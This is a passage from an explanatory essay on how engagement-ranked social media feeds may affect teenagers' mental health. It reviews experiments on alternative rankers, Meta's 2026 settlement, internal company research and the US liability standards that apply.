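Companies already test new rankers on random groups of users every week. To run such a trial, they would only have to keep one group on a chronological feed and another on the ranked feed for several months, then send both a short questionnaire. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, they would need about 12,500 people, a tiny fraction of Instagram's teenage users. Assigning whole schools or groups of friends together would take more people, but it would also measure effects that spread between friends.

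Outside researchers could learn a lot from better records even without an experiment. For each item a teenager saw, they would need to know whether she followed the account, searched for it or got it as a recommendation, how long she watched, and what the ranker had predicted. If she consented to having these records linked to daily mood ratings, researchers could see whether her recommendations change before or after her mood does. The records would also have let them distinguish between the two explanations for Meta's 10.5%.

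Bear and colleagues note that platforms rarely make such records available to researchers or policymakers. Less than a month before the inquest into Molly Russell's death began, and almost five years after she died, Meta handed over more than 1,200 of the Instagram posts she had engaged with, according to Leigh Day. Walker recommended that the government consider requiring platforms to retain the material that children view. In the University of Bristol briefing *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, the team behind the interviews calls for the regulator Ofcom to make platforms publish standardised evidence on how their recommendations work for children. Makarin and Mandile, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), also call for greater transparency, but urge regulators to be cautious because people get a lot of value from social media.

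Researchers may soon be able to compare algorithmic and chronological feeds among teenagers in the United States. According to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), teenagers there can choose a chronological feed of only the accounts they follow from December 2026, and parents who supervise an account can make it the default. Meta agreed to this in a legal settlement. Simply comparing teenagers who switch with those who don't would be misleading, because those who switch may be unusually worried about their social media use or have unusually strict parents.

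Meta could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which teenagers see a prompt about switching to the chronological feed. But if the prompt persuaded only an extra 10% of them to switch, and switching improved mood by 0.1 SD, the average difference between the groups would be 0.01 SD, and Meta would need more than 300,000 teenagers to detect it reliably. If Meta instead made the chronological feed the default for a random group, and 80% of them kept it, about 5,000 teenagers would be enough.

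## Can a recommender be designed to do less harm?

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative to engagement ranking, but it removes the benefits of ranking along with any harm. In the 2020 experiments, it reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources. A company could keep ranking but change what the ranker optimises for. It could also limit repetition, give users more control, redesign the screen around the feed or restrict the hours of use. Researchers and companies have tested most of these ideas, but few tests measured mood.

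### Ranking by what people say they value

YouTube and Facebook ask small samples of users to rate individual items, for example by giving a video stars or saying whether a post was worth their time. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how other users would respond, then add that prediction to the ranking score with its own weight.

Suppose a recommender is ranking two clips for a fifteen-year-old. It predicts that she would watch a workout clip for 40 seconds, with a 20% chance of saying in a survey that it was worth her time, and a school friend's clip for 25 seconds, with a 70% chance. If the score is the predicted seconds plus *w* times the chance of a positive survey answer, the workout clip scores 40 + 0.2*w* and the friend's clip scores 25 + 0.7*w*. The friend's clip ranks first only if *w* is above 30. A company that set *w* at 20 could truthfully say that it ranks by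 survey answers and still show her the workout clip first. Setting *w* at 50 would put the friend's clip first but reduce her predicted viewing time by 15 seconds, and a survey cannot determine whether the company should accept that loss.

YouTube has long used viewer surveys in its recommendations, as *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) notes, but it has published little about how much the surveys change what people watch. The New York Times reported in 2020 on a test in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and demote them. This reduced how many of those posts people saw, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then chose a weaker version, which left more bad posts in the feed and did not reduce visits.

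The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues included a public test of the same idea. The researchers re-sorted the tweets by how much each participant said they wanted to see them. This selection contained less anger and hostility towards the other political side, though it might also have reinforced echo chambers. A real ranker would probably do less well, because it would have to predict the answers, which the researchers already had.

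A ranker could subtract predicted regret from each item's score if the company asked people the next day what they wished they had skipped. People may remember that they scrolled for too long but not which clips kept them there, so their answers would be hard to trace to particular items. Optimising for long-term retention avoids surveys, but retention is an unreliable sign of value because people can keep using a platform out of habit or because others use it.

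### Five rankers over six months

Companies can also rank items by their content. In the experiment on news comments, moving constructive and curious comments up the page made readers rate the comments as more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to whole feeds in a much larger experiment, which randomly assigned 9,386 American adults either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from each platform and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and participants did not know which ranking they had.

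The five rankers made these changes:

- moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- did the same, and also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage
- replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable
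- inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible sources

On average, the five rankers had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), but participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD). This second effect was largest for the news ranker (0.068 SD) and the ranker that challenged stereotypes (0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and contrary opinions are unpleasant to read, and that these rankers may have displaced posts that people valued.

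This is weak evidence against redesigning feeds to improve mood, because the researchers chose four of the five rankers to reduce political hostility and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news. None targeted flattering photographs of strangers or videos that are hard to stop watching. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. About 3,700 people answered the final survey, so a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.07 SD before any adjustment for earlier answers. That is larger than the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020, so a new ranker could have helped by a plausible amount without the experiment detecting it.

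The results on engagement are more encouraging. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't always have to sacrifice engagement to achieve a social benefit. Their figures omit time on phones, and a company would also want to know the effect on its advertising income. Still, the experiment shows that outsiders can change a feed substantially without driving people away.

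### Limits on repetition

A single workout clip may do little harm, but twenty in a row might do more. A company can limit repetition by adjusting the list after scoring, without changing what the ranker predicts. X already does this by lowering the scores of an author's second and later posts. If a short-video app applied the same reductions to topics, three workout clips that each scored 1 would be rescored as 1, 0.625 and 0.4375, and a football clip with a score of 0.5 would move from fourth to third.

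Since 2023, YouTube has limited repeated recommendations to American teenagers of videos that idealise particular body types or fitness levels. This limit fits the evidence on body image, but it works only if software can recognise the theme. In the TikTok audit, engaged accounts received about 18 mental health videos in every 40. A cap of four would have removed about 14 of them, provided the software had recognised them all. A cap that relied on Meta's existing screening tools would have missed almost all the sensitive content in its study of teenagers, though a classifier built for the purpose should do better.

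It is harder to tell whether a video is harmful or helpful than to identify its subject. A cap on all videos about depression would also remove professional advice and people's accounts of recovery.

### More control for the user

A company could let people choose what their feeds are ranked by, instead of deciding what is good for them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that uses a language model to re-rank feeds by any of 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness. In the two-selves model, the advantage of such controls is that the reflective self can set them before the impulsive self sees the feed.

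Most people don't change default settings. Platformer reports that very few users adopted Meta's optional prompts to take a break. A good control that few people switch on may therefore help users less overall than a mediocre one that is on by default.

Controls for individual posts, such as the "not interested" button, also require people to react to each unwelcome post after it has appeared, and a teenager in a low mood may not bother.

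### Hidden likes and autoplay

Hiding like counts removes a public score that teenagers use to compare themselves with others, but Instagram's test of this, known internally as Project Daisy, showed no clear benefit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal slides, that employees saw no change in overall measures of wellbeing. Platformer reports that Meta has long called the results inconclusive. The state attorneys general who sued Meta alleged that it estimated hiding the counts would reduce advertising revenue by 1%, then declined to hide them by default. In 2023, 1% of Meta's advertising revenue was about $1.3 billion.

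Users in Instagram's public trial couldn't see how many likes other people's posts had, but could still look up their own. This may have hidden the less important number, because adolescents in the experiments by Lee and colleagues felt rejected when they themselves received few likes. A test that hid both numbers from teenagers and all their friends would be more informative. The average effect might still be near zero, since feedback can raise self-esteem as well as lower it.

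Turning off autoplay makes viewers decide whether to continue. Schaffner and colleagues tested this with 76 Netflix users and found that they watched less with autoplay off. The change may matter less on short-video apps, where people already have to swipe to get the next clip, but swiping takes so little effort that it is hardly a decision.

### Limits on time

A time limit reduces how much of a feed people see without changing the feed itself, so its effect depends largely on whether they can override it. Most adults in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues could not immediately override the limits they had set, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes for teenagers in 2023, but they could continue by entering a passcode. Their use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

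These limits restrict how long people use an app, whether or not that use is harmful. A girl with a two-hour limit can still spend both hours comparing herself with fitness influencers. Late-night limits have a stronger rationale because they stop the app from keeping people awake, and lost sleep is one of the better-supported routes from app use to low mood.

### How a sleep reminder increased late-night use

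Companies can also ask people to stop watching. One of China's largest short-video platforms tried this in spring 2022, and late-night use went up. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) call this result an "algorithmic nudge reversal" in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, it raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 am and 5 am for a randomly chosen 10% of its users, stopping for each user after one reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from that 10%. About 18% of that half received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

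During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 am and 5 am, and 2.18% more overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is just over two minutes a day. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app between 1 am and 5 am showed no difference, as one would expect if the boost caused the increase.

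Luo and colleagues explain the reversal as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the ranker underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake.
2. The boost pushed a celebrity's reminder into the feed in place of another video.
3. Some users responded well to the reminder. The ranker recorded this as interest in the video, although the message was to put the phone down.
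4. The platform's software used these responses to update its estimates of what those users liked, and began recommending more entertainment.
5. When the boost ended, the new estimates remained, so the feed continued to hold people's attention better than before.

The first step is the same kind of error that stopped the fifteen-year-old's app from showing her football clips. Showing some items at random can correct it, and the sleep campaign accidentally did something similar. The campaign improved the ranker by its own measure, because predictions of what people would watch became more accurate.

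The changes in the feed mostly support this account. The share of gaming videos in recommendations rose by 3.9% relative to the control group and that of anime by 2.2%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. But celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5%, and by 0.6% over the following eight weeks. The extra late-night use could also have caused the shift towards games, because the ranker uses the time of day and people may watch more gaming clips at 2 am.

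The celebrities may also have worked as advertisements and changed what users wanted. Luo and colleagues found that people became more likely to play the videos they were offered in almost every category, which could reflect better matching or a greater appetite for video. A stronger test would show everyone the reminders but exclude half of the responses from the ranker's training data. The effect is also surprisingly large for at most one boosted video per person, so the experiment needs replicating on another platform.

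The randomised comparison shows that the campaign increased use, whatever the reason. To avoid the same result, a company could show reminders outside the ranked feed and keep the responses out of its training data. It should also keep measuring use for weeks after a campaign ends, because this campaign would have seemed successful to anyone who counted only how many people saw the reminder.

### Meta's agreement of August 2026

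Meta will soon apply many of these ideas together for American teenagers. On 26 August 2026, it settled a lawsuit in which state attorneys general accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that drive compulsive use. The judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land (2026), and Meta has six months to change its products.

Sources differ on the size of the payment. Meta (2026) announced about $18 billion, while *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives "up to $17 billion". PPC Land reports that the agreement's exhibits set a maximum of $17.2 billion over ten years. Texas is on Meta's list of participants but not on California's, which may explain some of the difference. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions and making matching payments.

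The table shows the main settings for users under 18.

| Setting | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Personalised ranking | The teenager can choose a non-personalised feed; a parent can require it |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager can turn it off; a parent can require this |
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | Only a parent can relax it |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | Only a parent can relax it |

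Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours. It will also hide the number of likes and reactions by default, on teenagers' own posts as well as other people's, which goes further than Instagram's public trial did. The agreement bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and includes measures against repeated "Sensitive Aggregate Content". Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years.

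Only the non-personalised feed stops ranking content by engagement, and only for teenagers who choose it or whose parents insist on it. Measures against repeated sensitive content change the mix of posts, while hidden likes and the autoplay control change the interface. The time limit, night block and prompts restrict exposure to a feed that Meta can keep optimising as before. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, also objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta can still use behavioural data to work out how to hold users' attention.

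The daily limit slightly weakens Meta's incentive to optimise for time. Meta gains nothing from persuading a girl to scroll for a third hour if the app closes after two. But if she spends 50 minutes a day, Meta has as much reason as before to turn that into 70. The limit may not affect the average teenager much. By Haidt and Rausch's figures, American teenagers average about three hours a day on all social media other than YouTube, and that includes time on TikTok, Snapchat and other apps Meta doesn't own. The limit will mainly affect the heaviest users of Meta's apps, whom Haidt and Rausch worry about most.

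The auditor will examine whether Meta keeps its promises, not whether teenagers feel better as a result. A new research foundation may help answer the second question, because Meta has agreed to share data with it from users who consent. How much this helps will depend on who consents and whether the data include what the ranker recommended.

### Objections to changing the feed

All of these changes have drawbacks. The most obvious is that recommendations may get worse, as the Netflix estimates and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggest. Meta (2025) raised a related objection in a lawsuit against California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. It argued that its services help people share ideas and support one another, and that the US constitution protects this activity as free speech.

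How much people would lose depends on which benefits need personalisation. A chronological feed still shows a friend's holiday photographs, but it is a poor way for a teenager with a rare illness to find others who have it. Time limits can remove both benefits, so the exemption for messages matters. The privacy association IAPP notes that this exemption keeps teenagers in touch with peer support and emergency contacts. IAPP adds that a court blocked a Virginia law setting a one-hour daily limit, whereas a voluntary agreement like Meta's does not face the same free-speech objection.

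Teenagers may also move to other apps. Meta says that they "simply move to another" when one app restricts them, and urges TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules. Meta has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals, but evidence from adults supports its claim. If a girl who now spends three hours a day on Instagram behaved like the people who left Facebook in 2020, a two-hour limit would free an hour and she would spend 45 minutes of it on other apps, which might rank videos in much the same way. If YouTube and TikTok accept the rules, Meta's limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am.

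Rules for teenagers also require companies to know which users are teenagers. Meta plans to improve its technology for identifying users aged 13 to 17 who have given an adult's date of birth, and wants app stores to verify ages. Such checks involve processing more personal data about everyone, including adults. EPIC supports age checks that protect privacy, and welcomes the agreement's requirements to collect as little data as possible and to submit to yearly audits. Australia's experience suggests that many teenagers will get round the checks anyway.

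EPIC's proposal would reduce the need to identify children. By default, a platform could use only a person's expressly stated preferences to shape their feed, but adults could opt in to a feed based on their behaviour. The platform would then have to check the ages only of people who wanted the behaviour-based feed. The default feed would work less well for users who never state any preferences, and for those whose stated preferences differ from what they want to watch.

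## What did the companies know?

In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube filed a 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). It quotes hundreds of internal documents, often only a few words at a time, and the lawyers chose which words to quote. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later refused to throw out the claims of one of the districts, Breathitt County in Kentucky, because a jury could reasonably side with it. The ruling does not establish that everything in the brief is true.

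Some of Meta's research is easier to check because Meta or a court released the slides. Executives and former employees have also testified under oath, though most of them have an interest in defending the company or a grievance against it.

### Goals for time spent

Meta wanted teenagers to spend more time on its apps. In sworn pretrial testimony, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, described Zuckerberg as suggesting that "teen time spent be our top goal in 2017". According to the school districts' brief, Meta calculated that someone who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 to the company over their lifetime, more than someone who joined later in their teens, because they were likely to stay longest. One employee wrote, with a smiley, that the company needed to optimise for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" in chemistry lessons.

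Reuters reported that Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that Meta used to set goals for how much time users spent on its apps but had since changed its approach. At the same trial, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, said that YouTube aimed to give viewers value and not to make them addicted. In 2012 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached four years later.

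The states' trial in Oakland in August 2026 produced less testimony, because Meta settled before Zuckerberg was due to appear. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Mosseri defended Meta's progress on child safety and privacy. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and for how long people used its products.

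A target for time spent isn't evidence of harm. Most media companies want more of people's time, and in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that only wants to please people can still harm them by pursuing more of their time. But the targets do rule out the defence that teenagers' long hours of use were an accident. The evidence on whether Meta knew that those hours were doing damage is much more mixed.

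### The "one in three" slide

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. The most famous came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide came from a survey of Instagram users in six countries. Facebook explained how the survey worked in annotations it released with the slides. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions, each about whether they had experienced a particular problem in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Those who said yes to at least one were then asked follow-up questions about one of their problems, including how Instagram had affected it. The five possible answers to that question ranged from "made it a lot better" to "made it a lot worse".

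*What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) gave Meta's account and more of the numbers. The table shows how teenage girls who reported each problem said Instagram affected it. The 32.5% is the remainder after subtracting the other two answers.

| Problem | Made it better | No effect | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
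| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Raychoudhury, Meta's head of research, objected that the "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues. This is right, and it matters because if 40% of teenage girls had body image problems in a given month, 32.5% of that group would be 13% of all girls. But the mistake was in the slide's headline. The Journal itself described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues".

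Raychoudhury also pointed out that on the other 11 problems listed, girls were more likely to say that Instagram had made things better than worse, and that the survey could not establish cause and effect. The second point weakens the first, because if girls' opinions can't show that Instagram harmed their body image, they can't show that it relieved their loneliness either.

The most damaging objection is that fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image. They also weren't a random sample of users. Even with 150 randomly chosen girls, the margin of error on 32.5% would be about ±7.5 percentage points, and chance alone could explain why more girls answered "worse" than "better".

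### Feelings that "started on Instagram"

Meta released a second set of slides from 2019, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) summarises the methods behind the slides. Researchers surveyed 1,221 American and 1,282 British teenage Instagram users online. They also held two-hour focus groups in London and Los Angeles with 40 teenagers, apparently recruited partly because they had struggled with problems such as body image or loneliness.

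The survey asked, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" and listed 12 feelings, such as "Feeling like you're not attractive". It then asked teenagers who ticked at least one whether any of those feelings had started on Instagram. According to the school districts' brief, 41% of those who had felt unattractive and 24% of those who had felt not good enough said the feeling started there.

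Those percentages are probably about twice as high as they should be. Facebook explains in its annotations that the chart left out teenagers who had these feelings but said none of them started on Instagram. The chart showed 6% for suicidal thoughts in the United States and 13% in Britain, but only 16 of the roughly 2,600 teenagers surveyed (0.6%, which the company rounded up to 1%) traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram. That rate would still mean a lot of teenagers if it held for all of Instagram, but 16 people are far too few to tell whether it does.

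The annotations upset the researchers who had done the work, one of whom testified that they made it sound "like I was just guessing". But outside scientists shared some of Meta's doubts. Business Insider reports that more than 300 people signed an open letter to Zuckerberg, co-written by Przybylski, saying the company's methods fell short of the standards needed to study children's mental health. The signatories wanted Meta to open its research to independent scientists, while Meta used the same weaknesses to play down the findings.

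### The survey that Béjar described

Béjar returned to Instagram as a consultant in 2019. On the day Haugen testified to Congress in autumn 2021, he emailed Zuckerberg about his own daughter's bad experiences on the app (Fortune, 2023). He told the Senate in 2023 that he had also given evidence of such experiences to Mosseri and to Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer (Hendrix, 2023).

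Much of his evidence came from the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which ran for less than two weeks in summer 2021. Instagram (2024) described the method in internal slides that later became a court exhibit. A random sample of users each answered questions on five of 22 problems. One question was "Have you ever felt worse about yourself because of other peoples' posts on Instagram?" Among those aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said this had happened in the past seven days.

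Meta's main objection to the "one in three" headline doesn't apply here, because the question went to users in general, not only to those with a problem. The answers still can't show how bad the feeling was or how long it would have lasted without Instagram. People who had just had a bad experience may have been more willing to answer.

Of the people in the survey who felt worse about themselves because of a post, 64.9% said they didn't know the person who posted it, and only 15.5% knew that person offline. One would expect this if recommended posts from strangers made social comparison worse, but the survey didn't separate those posts from ones by celebrities and influencers whom people had chosen to follow.

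Instagram also had a kind of control group, because it had withheld the first half-year's wellbeing changes from some users. The survey compared these users with everyone else and found a significant improvement in only two of the problems that Instagram's teams had been working on, disturbing images and difficulty posting. Negative comparison was not one of the two, so either the work on it had made no detectable difference or nobody in that part of the company had been working on it. Staff had proposed a remedy that would change the feed itself, a cap on how much content from beauty and fashion influencers each user saw.

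According to Rappler, Béjar testified that researchers eventually estimated that 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Most such advances came through private messages, so this alarming survey finding is largely irrelevant to ranking.

### Compulsive use on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's researchers studied what they called "problematic use", avoiding the word "addiction". They defined it as frequent guilt or loss of control, combined with frequent harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. In 2018 they surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 3.1% as severe cases and 55% as mild ones. Meta published the 3.1% figure and called it an upper bound. In a 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, which used new questions, the figure was 12.5%.

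The school districts' brief treats the published figure as a deception. The figure does look wrong in hindsight, but Meta may not have had the second result when it published the first. The fourfold difference between the two results can't show that the problem was growing, because the questions and the countries had changed.

A later survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries found that about 20% of the teenagers felt they had little control over their use of Instagram. Those who felt this way also reported more interference with school, work or relationships. The researchers linked this feeling to Reels (short videos) and Explore (a page of recommendations), but also to notifications, which an app with a chronological feed could also send.

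In a chat quoted in the brief, one researcher wrote to another that "IG is a drug" and "We're basically pushers". The chat shows that at least one well-placed employee was worried, but it isn't a research finding. The researcher's theory that people were bingeing on Instagram until they "can't feel reward anymore" goes well beyond anything the surveys measured.

### Project Mercury

Meta started an experiment that could have tested cause and effect. In late 2019 its researchers designed a study, code-named Project Mercury, that would ask a randomly chosen group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as usual. The survey firm Nielsen would help collect questionnaires and records of phone use. The researchers thought their design was "of much higher quality" than existing studies.

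In Meta's pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then cancelled the project. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the plaintiffs' allegation that Meta stopped because it disliked the findings. Internally, Meta said that negative news coverage of the company had biased the participants' responses. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether that could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had withheld its research on cigarettes.

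Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the pilot was flawed and showed only the effect of participants' expectations, according to LegalReader. The criticism is reasonable, though it applies to nearly every trial of quitting social media. But the usual response to a flawed pilot is to fix the design, for example by paying the control group to leave for a shorter time.

In autumn 2020 Meta was helping to run a study with that design, the election experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and had no power to block its publication, so it is hard to believe that the company was determined never to find out. The small improvement that participants reported after leaving Facebook suggests that the direction of the effect found in the pilot was correct.

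Meta's answer to the Senate is harder to defend. In December 2020, senators asked whether Facebook could determine if greater use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and it answered "No". The pilot hadn't settled that question, because it tested the effect of quitting rather than how much girls used the app. But Facebook had everyone's usage records and surveyed thousands of its users, so it could have calculated a correlation. A more accurate answer would have been that it could find out, and that its early evidence on quitting was discouraging.

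### TikTok's findings

Most of what is publicly known about TikTok's research comes from lawsuits that state attorneys general filed in October 2024. Kentucky's lawyers did not properly redact parts of their complaint, and NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported the hidden passages. TikTok had calculated that a user was likely to form a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers noted that this could take under 35 minutes, because some videos last only eight seconds. They wrote that an average user was then likely to become addicted, though TikTok's own figure was for forming a habit.

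TikTok's own research found that "compulsive usage" correlated with increased anxiety and with loss of memory, empathy and analytical skills, and that it interfered with sleep, school and time with loved ones. As with the surveys of adolescents, the correlation does not show that the usage caused the harm.

The state's complaint also alleges that TikTok found too many "not attractive subjects" in its main feed and changed its ranking algorithm to show fewer of them. If so, the company deliberately raised the standard of looks that users compared themselves with, presumably to make the feed more appealing rather than to make anyone feel ugly.

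The documents also help explain why TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers barely reduced their use of the app. TikTok judged the prompt's success partly by whether it improved public trust in TikTok through media coverage, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent on the app. TikTok said the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

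### Was harm foreseeable?

None of this research proves that the apps harm the average teenager, and published studies are better evidence on that question. But designers can foresee a risk without proof. A survey of fewer than 150 girls, though too small to support a headline, is a good reason to run a larger study, especially for a company that can do so in a few weeks.

A few of the documents concern engagement optimisation directly. One includes a warning that "sophisticated reinforcement learning might increase the problem of tech addiction" in Facebook's and Instagram's feeds. Reinforcement learning trains software by rewarding it for the results it gets. In December 2020, a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience worried that the goal of driving more sessions, or visits, "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive" without giving users much more value. Kleinberg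 and colleagues later published a similar argument. At least some people at Meta therefore foresaw the mechanism, whether or not they were right about how much harm it did.

Hindsight makes such warnings look more decisive than they were. In a company with thousands of employees, someone will have predicted almost any outcome in writing, and lawyers who can search all the messages will find the employees who were worried. Judging whether executives ignored a clear warning would require knowing what else they were told at the time, including the surveys in which teenagers said Instagram helped them.

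Meta's response to the warnings was uneven. It added wellbeing guides and a way to report content about eating disorders, and kept studying which teenagers saw the most of that content. But according to the school districts' brief, it did not follow a senior researcher's recommendation to tell users how the product could affect how they saw themselves. A former employee testified that Instagram did not launch Reels in the way that best protected its youngest users. By Meta's own count, 17 of the more than 100 changes to Reels in the first half of 2021 made it less safe.

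The leaks and lawsuits may also have made companies warier of studying whether their products cause harm. Meta's 2023 study of 4,000 American teenagers went ahead only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about it, and one employee objected to its acronym, MYST, because it would sound "more interesting when/if it leaks". If internal research mainly serves as evidence against the company that paid for it, cautious executives will commission less of it, and future designers will know less about the harm their products may cause.

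## Does the law require proof of intent?

The law mostly doesn't require proof of intent. In the United States, a company can be liable for an injury it did not intend if it designed its service carelessly or failed to warn people of a danger it should have known about. Claimants generally have to prove a worse state of mind than carelessness only when they seek punitive damages, and even then they don't have to prove that the company meant to hurt anyone.

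| Claim | What the claimant must prove | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care, and this was a substantial factor in the harm | None beyond carelessness |
| Defective design | The product was less safe than consumers expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits | None; a careful company can lose |
| Negligent failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger users wouldn't notice | It knew of the danger, or should have |
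| Unfair practice (federal law) | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | None |
| Deceptive practice (federal law) | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | None, though some states require knowledge |
| Punitive damages (California) | Malice, oppression or fraud | At least conscious disregard of others' rights or safety, or a knowing deception |

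### Careless design and defective design

Negligence depends on what a reasonable designer would have done. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003), a standard jury instruction for product cases, requires proof that the defendant was negligent in designing the product, that the claimant was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The platform in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues could lose such a case, even though it wanted only to make its users happy, if a reasonable designer would have noticed that long visits no longer indicated that users were happy.

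Liability for defective design is stricter, because it doesn't depend on how careful the designer was. California has two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectation test, jurors ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* notes that jurors can draw on their own experience and on hindsight. Under the risk–benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

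Suppose an app has 10 million teenage users, and autoplay at night gives 1,000 of them a sleep disorder each year, causing each $50,000 of harm. Turning autoplay off at night would prevent $50 million of harm. If the change costs $10 million and deprives each teenager of $3 worth of enjoyment, its total cost is $40 million, and the existing design fails the test. If each teenager loses $5 worth of enjoyment, the total is $60 million and the design passes. Jurors don't calculate this explicitly, but the example shows that small benefits to the unharmed majority can decide the result.

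Californian jurors have not applied either test to social media. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state's cases in Los Angeles, ruled in October 2023 that the platforms are not "products" for this purpose. She reasoned that they aren't tangible, and that their proper function is too hard to define for anyone to weigh its benefits against its risks. She also thought that software that adapts to each user is more like a continuing course of conduct than a mass-produced object. The product liability claims in the first case therefore never reached the jury, which considered only negligence (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). But a federal judge handling a parallel group of cases let some product liability claims go ahead (*ECF 430 Order granting and denying in part*).

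Claims of deception depend on what a company told the public, so they can succeed without proof that an app made anyone ill, but they must rest on particular statements. In the state attorneys general's case against Meta, the judge complained in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion* (2026) that neither side had identified the statements at issue, and told the states to do so before trial. Meta settled in August without admitting liability, so there was no verdict on those statements.

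### Punitive damages and conscious disregard

Punitive damages are meant to punish, unlike compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for a loss. California allows punitive damages only if the claimant proves malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

California's *Civil Code section 3294* defines malice more broadly than ordinary English does. It includes intending to injure the claimant, but also "despicable conduct" carried on "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Hardly any drunk driver wants a crash, but Justice Richardson's 1979 opinion for the California Supreme Court, *24 Cal.3d 890*, concluded that driving drunk can amount to malice if the circumstances show that the driver consciously disregarded the probable consequences.

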